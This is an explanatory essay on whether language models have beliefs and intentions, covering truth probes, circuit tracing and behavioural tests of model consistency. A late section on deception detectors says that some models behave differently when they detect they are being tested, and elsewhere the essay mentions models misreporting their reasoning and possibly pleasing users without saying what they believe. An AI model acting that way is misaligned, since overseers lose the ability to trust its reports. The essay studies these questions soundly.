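Economists can find out how confident people are by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under one common rule, someone who reports a confidence of *x* that it will rain gets 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 70 percent, she can expect to earn 79 cents for saying so and 70 cents for claiming to be certain it will rain. Any report other than 70 percent lowers her expected payment, so she has a reason to be honest.

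Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive money from a bet and might not care about it if it could. They also consider the behaviour of language models too limited to reveal stable beliefs. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal marker that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and they set four standards it should meet before we treat it as a belief.

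The first requirement is accuracy, which means the marker should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. Philosophers make a similar assumption about people. Someone learning a stranger's language has to assume the stranger is mostly right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is much harder to test, and they want beliefs to explain why models perform so well.

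Coherence means that the model's markers should be consistent with each other. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. The marker should also work for combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

Uniformity requires that researchers can read the marker the same way on every subject. A marker that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail. The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the marker when deciding what to write. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper.

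A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the standards are justified in different ways. On most theories of belief, beliefs guide action, so the use standard is close to the ordinary meaning of "belief". Uniformity is required mainly because researchers couldn't otherwise apply a marker to new subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might keep track of truth piecemeal and would then have beliefs in a sense, and that on many accounts of belief no internal marker is necessary. A model that fails their standards may therefore still have beliefs, though researchers would have trouble measuring them.

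### A probe for truth

The simplest tool for finding such a marker is a linear probe. It can be written as a formula:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, often those for the last token of a statement. The term *w* · *h* is their weighted sum, as in the Othello probes, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* would be about 0.82, so the probe would classify the statement as true. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on statements they have labelled true or false.

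The figure of 0.82 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is "true", not the model's confidence. Researchers usually measure a model's confidence in other ways, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is that David Fincher did, ask it a hundred times who the director was and count how often it names him, or ask whether he was the director and read off the probability it gives to "True". Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They add that these techniques may not measure degrees of confidence even if models have them.

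The best-known early attempt to find beliefs with a probe is *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear formula. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained it on activations from two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, both small and old by today's standards. They trained the probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which statements on a topic were true. The probe was over 80 percent accurate on common facts.

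Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included ones like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would be right about half the time. The probe did badly even after some training on other negated statements.

What the probe had found wasn't a general marker of truth, but the model might still have had one that the probe failed to find. Similarly, the first linear probes of the Othello model missed its representation of the board.

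Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) went further by testing whether models use what a probe finds. They took the difference between a model's average activations for true statements and for false ones as a possible direction of truth. Then they asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, shifted its activations along this direction and checked whether its answer changed. Friedman and Duede report that these interventions could make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, and that Marks and Tegmark found a clear direction of truth in sufficiently large models.

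This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, but it covers only one narrow use. A model that relies on the marker when asked "true or false?" might not rely on it when recommending an umbrella. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction sometimes differed between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without a single marker for all of them.

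### Why negation caused so much trouble

Bürger and colleagues propose an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true statements from false ones in general, and another that also separates them but reverses for negated statements. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this could mislead a probe.

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Total |
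|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe only on the first two statements, it can use either direction, since both give the right answer. A probe that adds the two directions gets zero for both negated statements, so it can't distinguish true from false. If it relies more on the reversing direction, it gets the negated statements wrong. A probe that also trains on negated statements can learn to rely on the general direction, which Bürger and colleagues found worked for new topics and new kinds of statement. A lack of negated statements in training can't fully explain why Azaria and Mitchell's probe did badly, because it still did badly after some training on them.

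The reversing direction may have an ordinary use, which would answer Friedman and Duede's objection that a mind like ours would hardly have a whole direction for truth that it seldom used. Its value in the table shows whether each statement would be true without the "not". To decide whether it is true that penguins cannot fly, a person might well first consider whether they can. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that probes worked better at later layers for complex statements, as if the model evaluated the parts of a statement before the whole.

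More recent work has tested whether these markers survive smaller changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) selects the layer where each probe works best on the original statements, then tests the probe on altered versions of them. It concludes, in its subtitle, that "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance". That would be a failure of coherence, since a belief shouldn't depend on the wording of a sentence. It could also be a failure of the model itself. If the model learned a fact only in familiar wording, there might be no marker to find when the wording changes.

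Researchers still use probes like Azaria and Mitchell's. *LUMOS* (2026) applies one to multiple-choice questions by joining each question to each of its four possible answers, scoring all four and choosing the highest. This is easier than detecting belief, because the probe only has to score the right answer above three wrong ones, and its scores need not be comparable across questions.

### True, or just widely believed?

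Even a probe that could handle negation, new topics and changes of wording might be detecting something other than what the model takes to be true. Researchers have to train and test probes on uncontroversial statements. The true ones, unlike the false ones, also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and, as Herrmann and Levinstein suggest, believed by most Westerners. A probe for any of these properties would get nearly the same score as a probe for truth.

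Asking for coherence as well doesn't solve the problem. In 2022 Burns and colleagues developed a probe that relied mainly on coherence instead of labels, which let researchers use statements whose truth nobody knows. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't think it is both even and odd. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this probe also failed on negated statements. They argue that coherence isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs because too many other things are coherent, including what most Westerners believe.

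Researchers could use common misconceptions, such as the claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice, to test whether a probe detects truth or popular opinion. If the probe marks the claim as false, it probably isn't detecting what most people believe. But it could still be detecting what experts believe. That is much harder to rule out, because researchers rely on experts when they label the statements, and a probe for expert opinion would match those labels.

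Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in a model's activations, from its content, which is what it represents. A probe may find the vehicle without showing what the content is. Philosophers have long asked what makes a mental state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things, and we can similarly ask what makes a direction represent truth rather than expert opinion. Chalmers describes two common answers. A state's content may depend on what it carries information about, or on what the system uses it for. Neither answer helps much here, because truth and expert opinion coincide in most of the text that models learn from, and a model trained to predict what people write could use either. Knowing what people believe may often be more useful for predicting what they write than knowing what is true.

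The difference matters most for the questions people most want to ask. If a hospital wanted to know whether a model had noticed a danger that doctors had missed, a probe that tracks medical opinion wouldn't help. Nobody could have labelled such a case beforehand, so a probe's success on settled facts wouldn't show whether it tracks medical opinion.

### Believing and accepting

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing and arguing his case, without believing it, so she might not trust him with her savings. People can accept something in one situation and not in another, depending on what is at stake, but their beliefs are supposed to change only with the evidence.

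Friedman and Duede argue that today's probes can't tell whether a model believes a statement or only accepts it. A lawyer can accept a statement without believing it, and it will still guide what she says and fit with her other assumptions. People can accept statements on any subject, and the statements they accept are often true. So a state of acceptance could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, and the method wouldn't show whether a probe had found belief or acceptance.

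Researchers could try to separate belief from acceptance by changing the stakes. They might tell a model that a certain mushroom is edible, then ask about it once for a quiz and once for someone about to cook it. If the probe's reading for "this mushroom is edible" were lower in the second case, despite the same evidence, the state would look more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research task in itself. They don't show that the test is impossible, and a probe could be part of it, though researchers would have to use the probe across many situations.

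The result might still be hard to interpret. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so someone can believe one thing in one situation and something else in another. On that view, a reading that varied with the situation could still reflect a belief. Researchers would first have to decide how stable a belief must be, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### Does a model intend to rhyme?

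Circuit tracing has produced some of the best evidence that a language model plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't just pick a rhyme when it reached the last word, even though it writes one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

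The model had therefore represented a possible ending in advance, and this affected how it wrote the line. Whether it intended to end the line that way depends on what an intention is. The philosopher Iwan Williams, whose analysis Friedman and Duede report, compared findings like this one with conditions from Bratman's theory of intention. He looked at features that directly raise the probability of particular words, such as the one for "rabbit", and at function vectors. Researchers find a function vector by giving a model a few examples of a task and averaging the outputs of the components that matter most for performing it. The vector seems to represent the task itself, and activating it can make the model perform the task.

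| What an intention should do | What Williams concludes about the model's states |
|---|---|
| Have the job of bringing about what it represents | They plausibly do in some models |
| Be able to concern something well in the future | There is evidence for at least ten tokens ahead |
| Leave open how to carry it out | They can |
| Settle the matter and resist reconsideration | Doubtful, because alternatives keep some influence |
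| Fit with other intentions as part of a plan | Only partly, because they constrain one another loosely |

Someone who intends to take the train on Friday normally stops comparing trains with buses. Bratman thinks that settling such questions is much of the point of having intentions, because people can then make further plans that depend on the first. But a model that seems to have settled on ending a line with "hat" often writes a line that would also suit "cat", and "cat" also influences the wording. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

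Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep fallback plans. A hiker who intends to reach a summit may choose a route that passes a mountain hut in case the weather turns. The hut affects her route, but she is still committed to the summit. Likewise, the model may be committed to "hat" even though "cat" also has an influence.

The reply shows that the model could be committed despite Williams's evidence, but it doesn't show that it is. Two words that were merely competing could have the same effect. The hiker turns to the hut only if something goes wrong, and she won't give up the summit for a trivial reason. Researchers could test whether a model behaves similarly by slightly strengthening "cat" halfway through the line. If this often changed the ending, the model would seem uncommitted. If the ending changed only when "hat" became unusable, "cat" would look more like a fallback. Friedman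 and Duede favour observing models in many realistic situations, but observation couldn't replace this experiment, which depends on changing activations.

### Does ChatGPT have a mind?

Goldstein and Levinstein consider belief, desire and intention together. They ask whether language models have internal representations of the world, and whether the chatbots built on them have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong, but they leave the question about dispositions open, so they don't conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires.

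Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet all the conditions that several theories set for representation. Some philosophers think that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, while others also require that the state affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning or have a structure similar to what it represents. As an example of similar structure, probes have found that Llama 2's activations for place names are arranged in a way that closely matches real geography, although the model learned from text alone. Like Grzankowski, Goldstein and Levinstein also think that training can give a model's internal states their content.

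If they are right, we can conclude that models represent the world without choosing between the theories. However, their evidence comes from several models. The best example of researchers changing a representation and getting the expected effect comes from the small Othello model, while the map of places comes from Llama 2. This is good evidence that models of this general kind can meet each condition, but weaker evidence that any one state in a chatbot meets them all.

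The question about action is harder because Goldstein and Levinstein define desire in terms of action. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, they say that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They give two replies to the worry that a system that only produces text may not act at all: some models control robots, and a person who could communicate only through text would still have beliefs and desires.

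They see some signs of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the responding role. Coding agents, which are language models with programming tools, provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their approach when something fails. Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 complaint that language models do no long-term planning is therefore out of date.

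Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts about whether coding agents have desires or intentions, partly because an agent's goals come from the user's instructions and each session starts without any memory of earlier ones. These reasons seem weak. An employee can intend to finish a job that her manager gave her, and a person with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea. Their more serious doubt is that training may have given the agent a patchwork of tendencies that respond to different prompts and don't add up to a coherent set of goals.

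They think this kind of instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question's wording can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as steps towards one goal. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent, so a chatbot playing chess would want to win, while the same chatbot writing a poem on another day wouldn't care about chess. This might explain differences between conversations, but not why two wordings of the same question get different answers.

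They also raise the possibility that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. Interpretability researchers could help test this by checking whether a marker for truth stays the same while the model's answers change. But they would need a probe that stayed reliable when the wording changed, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* gives reason to doubt that they have one.

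It is easier to establish that a model represents something than that it is disposed to act in a certain way, because researchers can study representations one at a time. They can read a model's representation of one square on an Othello board, change it and see whether the model's next move fits the change. A disposition concerns what the model would do in countless situations, most of which nobody has tried. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore think it will be easier to settle whether models have beliefs if beliefs are internal representations, as Fodor held, than if they depend on behaviour alone, as Dennett held.

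But they don't think this removes the problem of instability. Fodor also thought that a belief has to play the right part in producing behaviour, and a representation that guides a model's answers under one wording but not another may not count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest having models play the same games under many different prompts to see whether their strategies stay the same.

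## Can behaviour settle these questions without looking inside?

The test that Goldstein and Levinstein suggest doesn't require looking inside a model. Some philosophers would start every inquiry into a model's mind with what it says and does, which they think is our best evidence of what it believes and intends. They also think that anyone who has used a chatbot already has plenty of this evidence.

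### From one answer to a whole mind

If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you reply that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and corrects it. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) treat these as plain observations and think any theory of language models should begin with them.

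Cappelen and Dever next argue from links between mental states. They hold that anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and it believes whatever it knows. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, much as people do, though they leave consciousness aside.

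Someone might accept that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but deny that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever object that answers are how we normally find out what people know, which is why teachers set tests. They add that if Claude didn't know, its answer would look like a fluke, and we would have no reason to ask it about geography again. That doesn't seem to follow, because a pocket calculator's answers are no fluke and we rely on them, but few people would say it knows arithmetic. Since reliable answers don't always require knowledge, we still have to ask whether Claude's do.

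Cappelen and Dever can reply that theirs is, as they call it, "an argument from evidence", and that they never meant the links as definitions. They don't claim that answering well is all there is to understanding, so Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, is not a counterexample. A man found standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand could be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt. A sceptic has to name something that Block's machine lacks, show that minds need it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

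The argument is therefore mainly about epistemic deference. If Cappelen and Dever are right, users are already well placed to judge whether a chatbot understands them, without waiting for interpretability researchers to confirm it. But Cappelen and Dever separate the question of whether models understand from that of what understanding is, and they concentrate on the first. "Understanding" could still turn out to refer to something with a hidden nature, as "gold" does.

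### Finding frogs before defining them

Many researchers first decide what belief or understanding requires and then check whether a model meets those requirements, as Herrmann and Levinstein do with their four standards. Cappelen and Dever call this "the Reverse" and think it is almost always a mistake. Biologists found and studied frogs without first having a theory of what makes something a frog, and they still disagree about whether ancestry, genes or interbreeding defines a species. Likewise, to find out whether someone speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to them. If we first needed a complete theory of Mandarin grammar, we could never find out, because linguists have not fully worked out the grammar of any human language.

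Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens who step out of a spaceship, speak English and tell jokes. They think it would be silly to insist on dissecting the aliens before agreeing that they understand us. We can likewise see that a humanoid robot walks, and so learn that walking doesn't require muscles.

These comparisons don't all support the same conclusion. We can tell that a robot walks by looking because "walk" applies to a way of moving, whatever produces it, so no later discovery about the motors would show that the robot had only seemed to walk. Frogs are more like gold, because scientists could discover that a particular specimen only looked like a frog. Observation can settle whether a model understands if understanding is like walking, but it only starts the inquiry if understanding is like gold. Cappelen and Dever accept that a finished theory might lead us to reject some of the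 observations it began with, so they can't rule out that findings about a model's internals might prove them wrong.

### How good are people at recognising minds?

The case for relying on behaviour depends largely on how far we can trust first impressions. Cappelen and Dever think that people are right well over 99 percent of the time about whether something has a mind. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object. The early chatbot ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, is weak evidence against this. In the best-known case, a company vice-president who thought he was typing to a colleague wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person. People have now spent far longer with ChatGPT and Claude, and most still say that these systems understand and answer them.

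People who say that ChatGPT told them something might not mean it literally. A person who says that her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if asked whether refrigerators get angry. Cappelen and Dever think that a person who says ChatGPT told her the way from Heathrow to central London would stand by it and add that the directions were detailed. They made up both conversations, so these show only how they expect people to talk. But people do seem to draw distinctions about what they attribute to ChatGPT. In a 2023 survey of American adults that Cappelen and Dever cite, only 10.5 percent thought it was sentient.

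People can tell from behaviour that other people have minds and refrigerators don't, but they may not judge chatbots as well. Someone who has never mistaken lead for gold can still be fooled by pyrite. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so people had little chance to learn to tell a mind from a very good imitation of one. The early chatbot ELIZA was easier to recognise as an imitation because it was a poor one.

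Developers also train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect the models to sound human whether or not they have human-like states. The rule for updating odds on new evidence shows why this matters:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | state) / P(behaviour | no state)

The fraction compares how likely the behaviour is if the model has the mental state with how likely it is if the model doesn't. Suppose a model would say "I'm worried about that" 90 percent of the time if it were worried and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who began with even odds that it was worried would end up at 9 to 8, or a probability of about 53 percent. The same words from a friend are much better evidence, because she would seldom say them if she weren't worried.

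### Everyday talk as a starting point

*Deflating Deflationism*, which Grzankowski and Shevlin wrote with Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, gives the best reply to the argument from training, the common claim that a model can't reason because it only predicts the next token. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical argument, and one way to do well on many such texts is to learn to reason. So the training doesn't show that a model lacks this ability, and it explains how the model could have acquired it.

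The four philosophers concede that the argument from training works better for reports of experience. A model that has read countless descriptions of pain can produce another one, and its training plausibly explains this completely. A model could easily write about pain without feeling any, but it is much less likely to solve a wide range of new logic problems without some ability to reason. The argument is therefore strong where a model only has to repeat what people say and weaker where it has to get something new right. Likewise, a long series of new decisions that all fit a belief is harder to explain by training alone than a model's statement that it holds the belief.

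*Deflating Deflationism* also considers the argument that a model lacks an ability because it fails some tests of it. A pupil who does well in his tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses in everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic. A single failure is weaker evidence that an ability is missing. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than letters, so the difficulty is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make comparable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know the Ark was Noah's.

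These replies lead to a more modest view than Cappelen and Dever's. We may attribute beliefs and desires to a chatbot unless we find good reason not to, much as someone may assume that a lifelong pen-pal has a mind. A theory that departs from everyday talk needs justification, such as an explanation of why so many people are mistaken. Botanists can give reasons for saying that kelp isn't a plant, but a definition that excluded half of what we call plants would be a poor account of the word.

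The permission covers only mental states that need not require much of whoever has them. This excludes consciousness, which may require a richly connected mind. The four philosophers use a lean version of Fodor's account of belief, on which a model believes something if it has an internal state that represents it as being so and plays the usual part in producing the model's behaviour. They accept that human belief may involve more, but they regard the lean kind as a real mental state, not a definition made up to suit the models.

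This choice gives interpretability research more authority than their starting point suggests. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to use probes to test whether a model has an internal state with the right content. A user's impressions can make it reasonable to assume that there is such a state, but the assumption would become doubtful if researchers searched well and found nothing like it. Grzankowski's view here is therefore consistent with his earlier argument that we have to look inside to find real intelligence.

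### Could researchers look inside and miss the reasoning?

Cappelen and Dever don't think interpretability research can settle whether a model reasons. They ask Claude how many ways a four-person race can end if exactly two runners tie. There are six ways to choose the pair and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so the answer is 36. Claude gives this answer even when they ask it not to write out its reasoning. A sceptic might say that real reasoning has intermediate steps, and that inside Claude there is only arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers could look for these steps, but Cappelen and Dever argue that finding them is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that the model reasons.

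To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a "Chomsky module", named after Noam Chomsky, the linguist who argued that speakers follow complex grammatical rules without being aware of them. The module is a part of the brain that contains these rules, but speakers rarely use it to build a sentence. They usually take a remembered sentence and swap some of the words. Now and then the module checks the result and corrects the shortcuts that went wrong. Someone who scanned a speaker's brain in mid-sentence would see only the shortcuts. Yet Cappelen and Dever say the speaker follows the rules, because the rules have shaped her shortcuts and determine whether her sentences are correct.

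The module could even be outside her head. A linguist who corrected her, or a community whose habits of speech follow the rules, would serve the same purpose. Cappelen and Dever infer that a model's reasoning might also depend partly on things outside the model, so researchers who find no logical steps inside it shouldn't conclude that it doesn't reason.

A researcher who watched the speaker for longer would detect the inner module, so the first version of the story is only a warning against looking too briefly. The second version is harder to answer, but it changes what "following a rule" means. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with an estimate and a memorised table. By Cappelen and Dever's reasoning, we could say that it follows the rules of arithmetic, since developers trained it on text written mostly by people who followed them, and 94 would be a wrong answer. But this doesn't make it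 true that the model carried the 1, as its explanation stated. People who ask whether a model reasoned its way to an answer usually want to know how it reached that answer, which the trace shows, whereas the rules only determine which answers are correct.

Friedman and Duede report the Chomsky module as the argument for both halves of the claim, but it supports only the first. For the second half, Cappelen and Dever turn to a network that recognises animals in pictures. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one unit, see a dog's snout in it and conclude that the network identifies dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researchers interpreted as a snout. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would be astonishing, but it wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

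This is a fair warning about every feature that researchers label after reading a list of examples. It has less force against experiments that change a feature and observe the result. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model and its answer changed to match, they had evidence of what the feature does in the model, not only of what it looks like to them. Cappelen and Dever accept that such data, combined with further philosophical argument, could support conclusions about thought. Their subheading, that interpretability "Can't Help Us Discover Mental States", overstates what they show. Behavioural evidence needs interpreting too, since the word "Paris" on a screen is just an arrangement of pixels until a reader interprets it.

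### An intention may have no place of its own

Even perfect tools might fail to find an intention if it isn't a single thing inside the model. Some developers hope to build a deception detector, which would read a model's activations and warn them when the model was deliberately misleading someone. This assumes that "it is trying to deceive me" describes something they can pick out in the computation. Descriptions of behaviour do occasionally match something inside the model. For example, researchers have found a single direction in some models' activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, but deception may not work the same way.

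Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a useful and accurate description of how the program played. But anyone who searched the code for a rule about bringing the queen out early would not have found one, because the tendency came from the way many other rules worked together.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point by describing a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is the way these places are organised. If intentions are like this, looking for one as a separate item is a mistake. Alternatively, a model might store the same fact several times and use a different copy depending on how a question is worded, or an intention might consist of many simpler states that researchers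 could find one by one.

The argument shows that failing to find a "deception feature" doesn't establish that a model is honest, but it doesn't show that the model's internals are irrelevant. If Ryle's visitor went inside the colleges and found that they were all empty film sets, he would be right to conclude that there was no university. Researchers could also look separately for the abilities that deception requires. To deceive someone on purpose, a model has to keep track of what that person believes and predict how its own words will change those beliefs. Each of these abilities might be recognisable inside the model even if deception as a whole is not.

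Relying on behaviour alone would be awkward, because a deceptive model's behaviour misleads by definition, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Feathers, electric fish and conversations

Friedman and Duede accept that both kinds of evidence are useful but want behaviour to come first. They borrow the idea from *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 article by John Krakauer and four other neuroscientists, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Someone who has watched birds knows that they fly by flapping their wings, and can then ask what feathers contribute.

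Their other example is a real discovery. Some fish produce a weak electric field and use distortions in it to find things in the dark. When two of these fish meet, each alters its signal so that they don't jam each other. Scientists studied this response by applying electric signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that signals reaching the whole body mostly came from other fish, while prey affected just a small area. When they tried local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

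The fish example is a good reason to study behaviour before deciding what to look for inside, but not to stop there, since the scientists discovered an inner mechanism. Friedman and Duede mostly draw this limited lesson, and they say that, unlike Cappelen and Dever, they expect interpretability research to contribute. But they also think researchers could answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether models have mental states.

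A language model's natural environment, they suggest, is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. In a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, models said whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Some models then debated the issue or faced attempts to persuade them, while others only read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views had often shifted, and their choices had shifted with them. A company that lets a model work through long conversations needs to know about such shifts, whether or not the views are beliefs.

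Friedman and Duede also cite evidence that when models make things up, their writing is measurably more like a story. A reader could therefore start by checking the passages that tell a smooth story, but can't conclude from the style alone that a given statement is false, because an accurate account of a historical event also reads like a story.

They want researchers to use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. This is demanding because the tester has to know how else a model might pass. Looking inside the model can help. For example, researchers traced the shortcut GPT-2 uses for sentences about John and Mary, which suggested a sentence on which it should fail.

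Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often misreport how they reached an answer, and that a result from one kind of conversation may not hold in another. They think slow progress is appropriate for such a new technology. That is sensible, but developers still can't test every situation in advance, which is why they wanted to look inside models in the first place.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

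Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to think of models as having beliefs. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 40 percent chance of kidney disease, that estimate should explain the probability she states, whether she orders a test and which bets she would accept. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number could similarly explain what a language model says and does.

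Nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, they read patients' details and judged whether each patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

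Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least a third, or if missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or it might have to accept or refuse a bet that won two points if the patient was sick and lost one if not. These are the same decision in different words. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking if

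*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, or in other words *p* > 1/(*r* + 1)

where *p* is the chance of disease. At 40 percent, the two-point bet gains 0.8 points and loses 0.6 on average, so a consistent doctor accepts it, and she also screens the patient under the other two descriptions. The researchers used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which correspond to thresholds of about 33, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each model had one hidden number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, and that its chance of deciding "yes" depended on *z* like this:

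P(yes) = σ(α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that also appears in the formula for a probe. The parameter α sets the model's overall tendency to answer yes, and β sets how sharply its answer depends on *z*. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, the model answers yes half the time when *z* is one third and 90 percent of the time when *z* is 0.6. The formula is deliberately simple because a complicated enough formula could fit one number to any behaviour, which would make the fit meaningless.

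The researchers estimated *z* for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50, and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve them. For the strongest models, the method still worked well on a way of asking the question and a subject area that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

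The best models could also report the number fairly well. Their stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models often treated equivalent questions differently, and many needed a higher *z* to say yes when the decision was described as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That no longer seems true of the best models for decisions like these.

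The results also bear on whether models believe things or only accept them. If they only accept them, their answers might shift with the stakes. When Smolin and Wilder changed the payoffs, the strongest models changed their decisions by nearly the right amount, as if their estimate of the probability had stayed the same. This looks more like belief than acceptance, but the test was mild because the stakes were only points and costs mentioned in a prompt.

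It is less clear what the belief belongs to. For each of 30 cases per area, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning and give five probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation might be a separate agent. But the conversations had a good deal in common, since answers from one often helped to predict answers from another.

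Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, someone could write a spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk from age, weight and blood pressure and then applies whichever threshold the user enters. A single number would predict its decisions perfectly, and the word "bet" would never affect them. Most people would still object to saying that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill, though Dennett might not.

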